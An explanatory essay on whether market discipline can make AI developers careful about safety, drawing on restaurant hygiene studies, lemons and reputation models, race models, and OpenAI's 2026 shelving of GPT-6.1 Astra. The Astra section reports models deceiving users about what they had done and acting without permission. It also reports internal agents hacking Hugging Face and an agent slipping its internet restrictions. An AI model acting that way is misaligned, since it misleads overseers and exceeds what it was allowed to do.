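# Whether consumer trust and market feedback can discipline AI developers on safety

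## How a market can punish an unsafe product

Market discipline is the pressure on a firm to be careful because it expects to lose customers or income if its product does harm. Economists have studied whether it exists in air travel, restaurant kitchens, car repair and medicine. The same question now arises for AI developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If customers reliably punish unsafe AI products, regulators and courts have less to do, but otherwise a careless developer can prosper.

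A market punishes an unsafe product when someone traces a harm to it, other people hear of the harm, and some of them buy elsewhere or pay less. A firm that expects this takes care beforehand, so when the mechanism works well, customers seldom have to punish it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists the assumptions behind this mechanism: the firm knows how safe its product is; customers can find out too, either before they buy or by watching what harm the product does; they prefer safer products and act on that preference; and the firm expects to deal with them for long enough that losing its reputation would hurt it.

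### The chain in a restaurant kitchen

A diner eats undercooked chicken and falls ill the next night. She may blame a virus, or a lunch she ate elsewhere. Even if she blames the right restaurant, she may tell only a few friends, or nobody. If she was just passing through town, the restaurant wouldn't have had her business again anyway. On most nights a careless kitchen makes nobody ill, and until it does, its customers don't learn how careless it is.

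Restaurants in Los Angeles in the 1990s show unusually clearly how much market discipline remains under these conditions. County inspectors scored every kitchen out of 100, but until January 1998 the health department kept the scores in its files unless a customer asked for them, which hardly anyone did. The inspectors could not issue fines and closed restaurants only in extreme cases, so they gave restaurants little reason to keep their kitchens clean. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) uses the scores of about 24,000 restaurants to test whether reputation had been keeping kitchens clean instead.

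Before the county began to post hygiene grades in restaurant windows, reputation already gave some restaurants a reason to keep clean. Chain restaurants scored about 82 or 83 on average, against 77 for all restaurants, probably because a customer who has a bad meal at one branch can avoid every branch. By the same logic, franchisees should cheat a little, since the owner of a single franchised unit keeps all the money saved on cleaning but bears only part of the damage to the brand. Across all chains, franchised units scored about one point below company-owned ones, though at McDonald's they scored slightly higher. At Burger King the gap was almost five points, and it disappeared after grades were posted. Some neighbourhoods also had consistently cleaner kitchens than others, and the posted grades changed that ranking. Jin and Leslie take this as a sign that diners in some areas had been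 learning more about their restaurants than diners elsewhere.

Yet about three-quarters of the city's restaurants fell short of an A before the grades went up. The problem seems to have been that customers lacked information. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score while the score was hidden. Once the grade was posted in the window, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. When the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores in San Francisco, purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the rest, and an explicit warning cut them by a further 9%, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with Yelp and the city. So customers did care about hygiene, and they responded more strongly when the information was hard to miss.

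It is much less certain that the grades reduced illness. Jin and Leslie had also credited the Los Angeles grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, a figure widely cited in policy debates. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began. Admissions then fell across the region, and the original method finds the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had made no such change. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their comparison with California as a whole but granted that the fall is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. That concession seems to leave the health claim with very little support. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue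 and inspection scores.

### What buyers can judge

Hygiene is harder to judge than taste, and economists classify qualities by how buyers can judge them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates a distinction Nelson drew in 1970 between search and experience qualities. Buyers can check a search quality, such as the style of a dress, before they pay. They discover an experience quality, such as the taste of canned tuna, by using the product, and their main power over the seller is to refuse to buy it again. An experience good is a product whose quality buyers learn by using it.

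In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient recovers but cannot tell whether the appendix was diseased. Car repair is another case, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

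Customers have much less information on which to base a seller's reputation when only the seller knows which service they need. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 people trade in laboratory markets where the seller knew whether a customer needed the cheap service or the expensive one and the customer did not. The markets worked much better when the rules obliged sellers to provide a service good enough to solve the customer's problem. Letting customers recognise sellers they had met before changed little, whereas earlier experiments with experience goods, which Dulleck and colleagues cite for contrast, had found that reputation did help. Customers in the credence-good markets knew only about their own dealings and not how a seller had treated others, so the results are weaker evidence about the effect of public scandal.

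An AI model is all of these kinds of good at once. A user can judge its tone in five minutes and find out whether its code runs by running it. The user may never learn whether its advice about a rash or a tax return was sound, and no ordinary customer can test whether the model would help a stranger plan a cyberattack. Askell and colleagues compare AI customers to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the aviation software.

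### The market for lemons

Buyers who cannot judge quality also harm the sellers of good products. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account, takes used cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Suppose owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. If everyone could see each car's quality, every car would be sold, at an average gain of $500.

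Now suppose only the owners know how good their cars are. The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so buyers might begin by offering $1,500. Owners whose cars are worth more than that to them won't sell. The remaining cars are worth an average of $750 to their owners and $1,125 to buyers, so buyers lower their offer to $1,125. More of the good cars leave the market, and those that remain are worth an average of about $844 to buyers. At a price *p*, the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and only three-quarters of *p* to buyers. Offers therefore keep falling and no car sells, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

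The quality of a used car in Akerlof's model is fixed, but a firm chooses how much to spend on safety, so the problem becomes underspending. A restaurant that scrubs its kitchen floors, or a developer that tests a model for three more months, pays the full cost and cannot charge for it if customers see no difference. Akerlof's sellers also know exactly what they are selling, while AI developers cannot reliably predict how their models will behave. They know far more about the models than customers do, but even an honest developer can be wrong about the safety of its own product.

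Used cars do sell in real markets, and Akerlof discusses why. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller. Licences keep out some incompetent practitioners. Brand names give the customer "a means of retaliation", because a disappointed buyer can avoid everything else sold under the name. He also mentions restaurant chains, which in the United States cluster along highways, where few customers are local enough to know the independent restaurants.

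### Customers, and people who never were

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, and informing buyers better does not remove it. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault. A driver has reason to care about such a fault, but it also endangers pedestrians, who took no part in the sale. Restaurants are a favourable case for market discipline partly because the customer is usually the one who gets ill.

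AI products often harm people other than the customer. Askell and colleagues point out that when a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, any bias in it harms the defendants, not the court. Sometimes the customer even wants the harmful output, as when someone uses an image model to make a fake nude of a classmate, and a developer that blocks the request may lose that customer.

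Customers have different kinds of leverage over a developer. When free users leave, the developer loses future subscriptions and whatever it earns from their attention or data. Subscribers can cancel. Business buyers, meaning companies and public bodies that take a model for their own staff, spend far more each and can demand test results before they sign. Deployers, companies that build a developer's model into their own product or service, may have the skill to compare models and the motive to switch, since their own name is on the product. But a deployer's customers may not know whose model they are using. For example, a patient misled by a clinic's chatbot may have seen only the clinic's name.

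The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in law, where responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and a harm is hard to trace to any particular design choice. The report also notes that a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can appear in many brands' products at once.

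### Which harms customers will notice

Bengio and colleagues group the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Grouping risks by who bears the harm and how soon it becomes visible is more useful for understanding market discipline.

| | Shows within hours or days | Shows after months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Falls on the user or buyer** | Code that fails; an invented fact that the user catches | Bad advice about health or money; skills that fade from disuse |
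| **Falls on other people** | Scams; fake intimate images; cyberattacks | Lost jobs; bias visible only in statistics; less trust in anything online |

The chain should work best in the top left, where customers are hurt, know it, and can leave right away. These harms are also generally the mildest. In the bottom left, victims know that something has happened to them but often don't know which model was involved, and they have no subscription to cancel. On the right, harms appear slowly. Developers replace their models every few months, so the model behind a harm may no longer be on sale by the time the harm becomes visible.

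A catastrophe doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. It would hurt customers, non-customers and the developer itself, so the developer has some selfish reason to prevent it. But a firm can lose no more than it owns, however large the damage, so Askell and colleagues suspect that firms will give such risks too little weight. They also observe that customers who learn about safety from failures learn nothing useful from one that can't be undone.

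### Three positions

Some people expect customers to discipline developers, because a developer's future income depends on trust and is worth more than anything it could save by cutting corners. Others, including Askell and colleagues, fear that competition will make developers less careful, since a developer that spends time on safety may lose the market to a faster rival. A third view is that markets reward safety only where institutions such as regulators, auditors and insurers supply the information that customers lack. Many people hold both the second and third views.

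The disagreement is largely about facts. People disagree about whether anyone can trace a harm to the model behind it, which is difficult even with food poisoning. They also disagree about whether users prefer the safer product when they can identify it. Los Angeles diners did, but a clean kitchen doesn't make food taste worse, whereas a cautious model may refuse requests or tell users they are mistaken. It is also disputed whether customers leave after a public failure and stay away long enough to hurt the developer, and whether institutions can restore market pressure where it fails. Los Angeles needed little more than hygiene grades in restaurant windows, because inspectors already had an agreed way to score a kitchen. By Bengio and colleagues' account of AI testing, nobody yet has a score that reliably predicts how a model will behave once the public is using it.

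## The case that customers will make AI developers careful

Guillaume Verdon expects business customers to make AI developers careful. He is a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic and helped start effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he answers the charge that this is reckless by arguing that whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does. A company that has to answer for its own product, he says, won't want to build it on an unreliable model, so "the market will positively select for AIs that are more reliable, more safe".

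Verdon prefers market pressure to regulation because he expects the largest AI companies to write the rules in their own favour. When Fridman asked about independent audits, Verdon replied that auditing firms would spring up by themselves, since customers would want to see test results from a third party. Fridman later objected that buyers often lack information and that some people manipulate markets, and Verdon answered that this is why people need freedom of speech and information. That freedom helps when somebody outside the company knows of a fault and wants to publish it, but not much when only the developer knows. Verdon's argument also assumes that the law holds businesses liable for the AI they use, because a clinic that doesn't have to pay for its chatbot's bad advice has less reason to look for a safer model.

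Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company Mechanize, expects customers and regulators to shape the values of future AI systems more than the developers' own values do. Companies that ignore what customers want generally lose out to companies that don't, and he thinks this was already true of products such as GPT-4. He sees no strong reason to expect this to change with later, more general AI, though many people who accept it about chatbots imagine that such an AI will reflect whatever the first team to build it intends. He concedes that the economics of training may leave very few developers, which would weaken competition, and that a government could take over the field. He also assumes that developers will learn to make a model do what they intend, so he is predicting which values they will choose to build in. Customers may well choose values that are bad for other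 people.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a developer must solve alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what people intend, before it can sell a very powerful model. He thinks no board would approve a release while newspapers were reporting that serious experts expected the model to hurt people. He compares the public mood in 2023 to that of February 2020, when hardly anyone seemed worried about covid a few weeks before the lockdowns. The pressure he describes comes from governments, journalists and employees at least as much as from customers. It also works only if people can tell an aligned model from one that merely looks aligned, because both sell equally well until something goes wrong.

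Anthropic hopes to start what it calls a "race to the top". In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required certain safety measures to be ready before it trained or released more capable models. Anthropic suggested that if other leading developers adopted similar rules, competition would push them to solve safety problems, because they could not move on to their next models until they did. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also described recruitment as another way to influence rivals. Some researchers joined Anthropic for its work on what happens inside models, and the company encouraged them to say so to the firms they had turned down. Anthropic loses its advantage when rivals copy a practice, which Amodei regards as the goal. Customers play a fairly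 small part in this version, since a developer could win such a race by appealing to researchers and governments even if most of its users had never heard of the policy.

### What a good name is worth

All four arguments depend on a developer gaining more from being trusted than from cutting corners. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) work out when this is true for a firm that sells an experience good. The firm can always sell a shoddy product once at full price, but it won't if customers normally pay enough above cost that keeping them is worth more than cheating them. This extra profit, which the firm loses if customers stop trusting it, is the reputation premium.

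A simple version shows how large the premium has to be. Suppose a firm earns a profit of *m* a year from a safe product and could save *g* a year by skipping safety work. If it skips the work, there is a chance *q* each year that customers find out and leave for good. The firm discounts the future at a rate *r*, so it values 1 + *r* next year the same as 1 today.

A careful firm earns *m* every year without end, which is worth *m*/*r* today. A careless firm earns *m* + *g* a year, but only until customers find out, and that is worth (*m* + *g*)/(*r* + *q*). The chance of discovery acts like an addition to the discount rate, because each year's profit is less likely to arrive than the last. Safety pays when

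*m*/*r* ≥ (*m* + *g*)/(*r* + *q*).

Multiplying out and cancelling *rm* on both sides leaves

*mq* ≥ *rg*.

A firm loses nothing by being careful if its annual profit, multiplied by the annual chance of losing that profit through carelessness, is at least the discount rate multiplied by what carelessness saves each year. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and the saving is 10 a year. If customers are certain to find out within the year, the firm needs an annual profit of only 1 to meet this condition. If the chance is 2% a year, it needs a profit of 50. At that 2% chance, a firm that earns 1 a year is worth 10 if it is careful and about 92 if it isn't.

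Some customers may stay or come back. Suppose the firm permanently loses only a share *s* of its profit once customers find out, and is careful from then on. The same steps give *mqs* ≥ *rg*, so for safety to pay, a firm that would lose a fifth of its profit must earn five times as much as one that would lose all of it.

| Chance per year that customers find out | Profit needed if all customers leave for good | Profit needed if the firm loses a fifth of its profit |
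|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 50 |
| 2% | 50 | 250 |

The condition does not include the size of the harm. A fault that costs strangers a billion dollars gives the firm no more reason to be careful than one that costs them a hundred dollars, unless customers are more likely to hear about it or to leave because of it. This is the main limit of the reputation argument, and it applies even when the mechanism works perfectly.

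Careful firms have accidents too, and customers often can't tell bad luck from carelessness. Suppose customers leave after any serious accident, and a careful firm has a 5% chance of one each year and a careless firm 7%. Carelessness still adds two percentage points to the risk, as in the bottom row of the table, but the careful firm now needs a profit of 75 instead of 50. It has less future profit to protect because it may lose its customers anyway. AI developers are in roughly this position, since their own models can surprise them.

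*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) explains why new firms need not compete away the premium that trusted firms earn above their costs. A newcomer has no reputation, so customers will pay it only what they would pay for a low-quality product. It must therefore sell good products at a loss until customers learn how good they are, and the premium it earns later is the return on that early loss. In Shapiro's basic case, the premium equals the interest on what the firm could save by cheating, which is the condition above when discovery is certain (*m* = *rg*). Klein and Leffler reach a similar conclusion with a model in which firms spend the premium in advance on things that would be worthless without customers' trust, such as advertising or an expensive sign. Customers can take this spending as evidence that the firm plans to stay.

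A crowded market can still contain careful firms, and a developer that gives away a good chatbot at a loss may be building a reputation, as newcomers do in Shapiro's model. But this requires customers who will pay a premium for quality and a firm that expects to stay in business long enough to collect it. A developer that expects one company to win the whole market within two years gives little weight to profits after that, and race models of AI development start from this situation.

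Shapiro also found that a legal minimum standard makes reputation more effective. The standard raises the lowest quality a firm can sell, which reduces what the firm could save by cheating, so customers can trust the firm while paying a smaller premium. This finding is more consistent with Verdon's reliance on liability than with his hostility to regulation.

### When the customer is another company

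Much of an AI developer's income comes from deployers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much deployers and the developer will each pay for safety. Its example is competing travel agencies that use the same AI model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the developer's.

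The developer moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over a fee for access, decides how much further safety training to pay for itself, and finally decides how much to produce. Everyone looks ahead, so the developer chooses its spending knowing how the deployers will respond. Accidents become rarer as safety training grows, with diminishing returns. In symbols, a deployer's cost per unit is

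*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *k* is the amount of safety data the deployer collects and *n* the amount the developer collects. The term *b* sets how much accidents cost, and β how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

Each deployer has a target level of safety and pays for whatever the developer has not supplied. When the developer spends more, deployers spend less by the same amount, until the developer alone meets their target. Additional spending by the developer never lowers total spending, but raises it only after that point.

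Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, which is the paper's most encouraging result for the market position. A travel agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because it only moves from one firm to another. By Tsoy's formulas, a deployer gains (2 + γ(*N* − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much from reducing its own costs as the industry does, where *N* is the number of deployers and γ measures how similar their products are (0 for unrelated and 1 for identical). For five deployers and γ = 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3.

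Maximum industry profit is a low standard, however. Tsoy also compares the deployers' choices with the safety level that would be best for firms and consumers together, and the same five deployers fall slightly short of it. They would exceed it only if their products were more alike or there were more than seven of them. Even this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. More competitors can also mean less safety overall. Each additional deployer reduces the others' profits, so each has less business to protect and aims for less safety. Once there are many deployers, the effect can reverse, because a developer that makes one model safer can collect a little more from all of them.

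The developer may spend too little on safety. Accidents don't hurt its reputation, and it gains from safety only because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model. The size of that increase depends on its bargaining power. If it captures half of the benefit, charges a flat fee, and ρ is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects only about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry, as long as deployers still do some safety training of their own. The deployers would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but each bargains separately and none has a reason to pay for the others' benefit.

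This is Verdon's argument set out step by step, and it is more convincing for deployers than for the companies that train the models. Competition among developers doesn't fix this weakness. When Tsoy sketches a market with several developers, access fees fall but spending on safety stays the same. That result follows partly from his assumption that the public blames only deployers, which leaves developers without the kind of reputation that Klein and Leffler's firms are protecting. Developers such as OpenAI do have that kind of reputation because they sell to the public under their own names, so the assumption is probably too pessimistic for them.

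Other assumptions favor the market. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost deployers money, so his theory cannot show whether real customers notice accidents and leave. He also assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. He restricts the analysis to frequent, fairly small errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, whose rate falls smoothly as training data grow, and he explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. A disaster that happens once has no smooth error rate that a travel agency could use to work out how much to pay for prevention.

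### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up a product for the sake of safety, as the market position predicts. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company, a leading developer, confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* interview carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The new model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, and less likely to give up on them. But it was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

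Reputation explains a good deal of this, because paying customers would discover both faults. A programmer whose AI agent claims to have run tests that it never ran will probably find out within days, and can switch to a competitor the same day. OpenAI was also selling its models as trustworthy. The predecessor's launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises it as the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told customers that meeting the safety and alignment standards had taken extra time but that the model would be "worth the wait". A successor that lied more often would have discredited that claim within weeks. OpenAI also had investors to consider. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to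 sell shares to the public, and a share price falls as soon as investors expect customers to leave.

In terms of the simple formula, OpenAI faced a high chance of discovery and had little to gain from releasing the new version. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so by shelving the new version it gave up only the difference between two models less than a month apart. Concern for reputation should make a developer careful in a case this easy. There would be much stronger evidence that it works if a developer withheld a model that had no predecessor on sale and whose faults would harm only people who weren't its customers.

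The law played a less direct part. Jain cited the company's own standards, not a legal prohibition. California and the European Union do regulate developers of the most capable models, but OpenAI (2026) describes some of its internal safety practices as going beyond what the law requires. The government did restrain the earlier launch of GPT-5.6. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit that model at first to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No such request is on record for GPT-6.1 Astra.

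The threat of new law is harder to dismiss. Over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. In July, members of Congress introduced a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut their models down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI announced in August that it was slowing its development, just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that failed to do so, TechSpot reported. A company in that position has good reason to care about its reputation for being careful, but among legislators rather than customers.

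Conscience is the hardest explanation to test, because a company that cared about safety would issue the same statements as one that only wanted to seem caring. OpenAI, for example, has committed itself to voluntary industry standards and quotes its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution". Its behaviour is slightly better evidence. A firm that cared only about its customers' trust would be strict about the models it sells and lax about those it keeps for internal use, and there is some sign of this at OpenAI. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain described the bar as particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users. Many of the summer's known incidents involved internal models that the company had never meant to release. But a conscientious firm might also set a higher bar for a model that millions of people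 will use, so this pattern doesn't settle whether OpenAI is acting from conscience.

Customer pressure explains some of OpenAI's other choices less well. Mint reported that a week before OpenAI shelved the model, it had paused training on its most capable models because an agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. No customer had bought that agent's services. GPT-6 Astra also refuses to write working demonstrations of how to exploit a security flaw, which some paying security researchers would find useful. That refusal mostly protects people who are not OpenAI's customers. Fear of regulation, concern for the public, or both probably explain these choices better than the wish to keep subscribers.

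Customer trust was probably enough to justify shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was the deciding reason. For the market to discipline developers more generally, caution must be profitable even when it is expensive. Earlier in September Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, said that people want to know AI is being developed safely, but also asked for policies that apply across the industry rather than to one company. A developer could slow down by itself and take its rivals' business if customers rewarded caution enough, but these executives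 seem to doubt that they would.

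## The case that competition makes AI developers less careful

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that in September 2026 OpenAI was asking for someone to slow the whole race. Companies in a race may all prefer a slower one, while each expects to lose if it slows down alone. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that AI development could become this kind of collective action problem.

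Firms in most industries have to be careful because customers may leave, injured people may sue, and regulators may step in. People who make this case argue that all three pressures are weaker for AI. Customers cannot inspect a model. Courts struggle when a harm has many contributing causes, as when people gradually stop trusting what they read online. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

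When Askell and colleagues wrote, hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. Since then, the European Union, California and South Korea have passed such laws, and 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how much effect the laws will have, and they cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

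Competition then weakens whatever incentives remain. Safety work takes money and time, and sometimes it means not selling a product. If coming first pays more than coming second, a company can gain on its rivals by moving money from safety to speed. The rivals respond by doing the same, and they all end up roughly where they started in the race, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues suggest that this could go on until winning is barely worth anything.

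A price war is also a failure of companies to cooperate, but the public gains from it, whereas competing by cutting safety hurts both the public and the companies. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid a race to cut safety mainly because regulators, courts and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. Employees who care how their products affect people push companies to be more careful.

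### Safety that wins no customers

Competition often makes products safer. In an online exchange with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, one critic pointed out that makers of cars and baby products advertise safety because customers will pay for it. The critic agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but only because of externalities, meaning the danger to people other than the developer and its customers. Without that danger, the critic argued, competition would not be much of a problem.

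Dafoe replied that they were using the word "safety" differently. He meant the part of safety that remains after a company has done everything that helps it compete. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is safer and also sells better, so competition encourages developers to build one. But a safeguard that stops the same chatbot from helping a stranger plan a cyberattack attracts few customers, and it uses money the developer could have spent on competing. Most harm to people who aren't customers, including people not yet born, falls into this neglected part.

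Dafoe also thinks that a race can turn out badly even if it harms no outsiders. People sometimes accept a danger to themselves to keep up with a competitor, and every step a company takes towards winning lowers its rivals' chances, a harm the company ignores. The pressure should be greatest when companies are nearly level, because a little more effort may then decide who wins. A company with a long lead has less to gain from cutting safety.

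Buyers don't always pay for safety features, even ones that protect them. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only 2% of its buyers took them.

### Two firms decide when to release

Whether firms race depends on what they gain by going first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study this with two identical firms that each have an AI model ready and can release it now or wait one period. The model may be unsafe, in which case releasing it immediately causes a catastrophe. The firm then withdraws the model and pays for some of the harm, an amount called its liability. If both firms are selling, they split the market and each bears half of the liability it would bear alone.

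A firm that delays its release can use the time to beta test its model. Testing never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. Because developers build their models in similar ways, if one firm's model is unsafe, its rival's is more likely to be unsafe too. A firm that waits can therefore also learn about its own model from what happens after its rival releases.

Choi and colleagues also assume a first-mover advantage. A firm that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives. They expect this in AI because users' corrections and requests help a developer improve its model, a developer's best model helps its staff build the next one, and customers dislike switching once an assistant has learned their habits.

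Suppose that the whole market is worth 100 a period to a firm with a safe model, that the liability for an unsafe one is 1,000, and that the chance of its being unsafe is 10%. Suppose also that the test is perfect, that the models are either both safe or both unsafe, and that a firm that goes first keeps 80% of the market. The formulas in the paper then give one firm's expected profit over the two periods, counting both periods equally:

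| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm releases now** | 40 | 62 |
| **Firm waits** | 18 | 45 |

If both firms release now, each expects 90 from sales minus 50 for its share of the liability, for a net of 40. If both wait, they give up the first period's sales, but the test removes the risk and each expects 45, so both are better off. However, if only one firm waits, the firm that releases now earns 62 and the one that waits earns 18. Each firm therefore earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and earn 40. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

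The result depends heavily on the first-mover advantage. In this example, the firms are bound to race only if the first to release keeps more than about 61% of the market. Below about 56%, each prefers to wait whatever its rival does. Between those figures, each firm does best by copying the other. At 58%, a firm whose rival waits earns 45 by waiting and 42 by releasing. If its rival has released, it earns 40 by releasing too and 38 by waiting. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by fear of missing out. It should be easier to prevent than the race in the table, because a firm that trusts its rival to wait has no reason to go first.

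When testing is good, firms are more likely to race if their models are similar. If each of two models has a 10% chance of being unsafe, both are safe 81% of the time when the risks are independent and 90% of the time when the models share every flaw. When both models are more likely to be safe, a firm is more likely to face a competitor later, so it gains more by entering the market first.

In this theoretical model, the firms race even though everyone finds out immediately if an AI system is unsafe, and its maker can't sell it again. Customers already have the kind of information that Los Angeles diners lacked before restaurants posted hygiene grades, so better information alone would not stop this race.

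### When each firm waits for the other

Competition can also make firms slower. Suppose now that the chance of an unsafe model is 13%, the test catches only three-quarters of unsafe models, and a firm that goes first keeps just 55% of the market. The other numbers stay the same.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm releases now** | 22 | 5 |
| **Firm waits** | 39 | 15 |

Waiting is now the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival releases, the firm that waits learns from the rival's experience whether its own model is safe, since the two models share every flaw. So both firms wait and earn 15 each, although they would have earned 22 each by releasing at once. They also have to rely on their tests, which miss a quarter of unsafe models.

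Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry because the firms' combined profit is lower than it could be, but the public may be better off. The paper shows that society does best when neither firm releases early, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm and the two periods count about equally.

In a version of the model where the liability equals one period's profit, the outcome also depends on how likely the AI model is to be unsafe. When that chance is only a little above one half, the firms may race. As it rises, they begin to wait for each other, and above about 73% neither would release early even if they could coordinate. So the firms race over AI models they think have a fair chance of being safe.

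### When profit and the public interest agree

A firm without competitors still ignores two things when it decides on a release date: the benefit to consumers beyond its own profit, and the harm beyond its liability. Choi and colleagues find that the two omissions cancel out when they are in proportion. If profit from a safe model is 1, consumers gain *C*, and an unsafe model does harm *D*, the right liability is

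*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

For example, if consumers gain 200 whenever the firm earns 100, the firm receives a third of the total benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would be more cautious than is best for society, because it would receive only part of the benefit of a success.

A liability that is right for a single firm can be too low when firms compete. Suppose that consumers gain 200 in the racing example and that an unsafe model does harm worth 3,000, so that the right liability for a single firm is 1,000. At that level, one owner of both firms would wait, which is also best for society, but two competing owners would still race. Liability would have to rise above 1,440 before each preferred to wait whatever the other did.

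### Racing at a loss

Firms in that model choose only when to release, but in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first. Safety work makes AGI less likely to end in "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm, including those that did not build it.

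Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. They also find a critical number of firms above which even the winner should expect to lose from building AGI, rather than gain, yet the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

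For example, suppose that winning the race to build AGI is worth 100 if all goes well, that doom would cost each firm 400, and that the chance of doom is 25% whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is then 75 minus 100, or –25, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm expects –100 if it stays out and –62.5 if it joins with an even chance of winning. The firm therefore does better by joining, even though its expected payoff is negative.

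In the full model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more work on both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few developers. People who expect customers to discipline developers usually want many competitors, so that customers can switch, but by this account each additional competitor also makes the race more dangerous.

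A single firm can still help by convincingly committing to a slower, safer path. Its rivals then have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Anthropic's "race to the top" has a similar aim but relies on rivals copying its safety practices.

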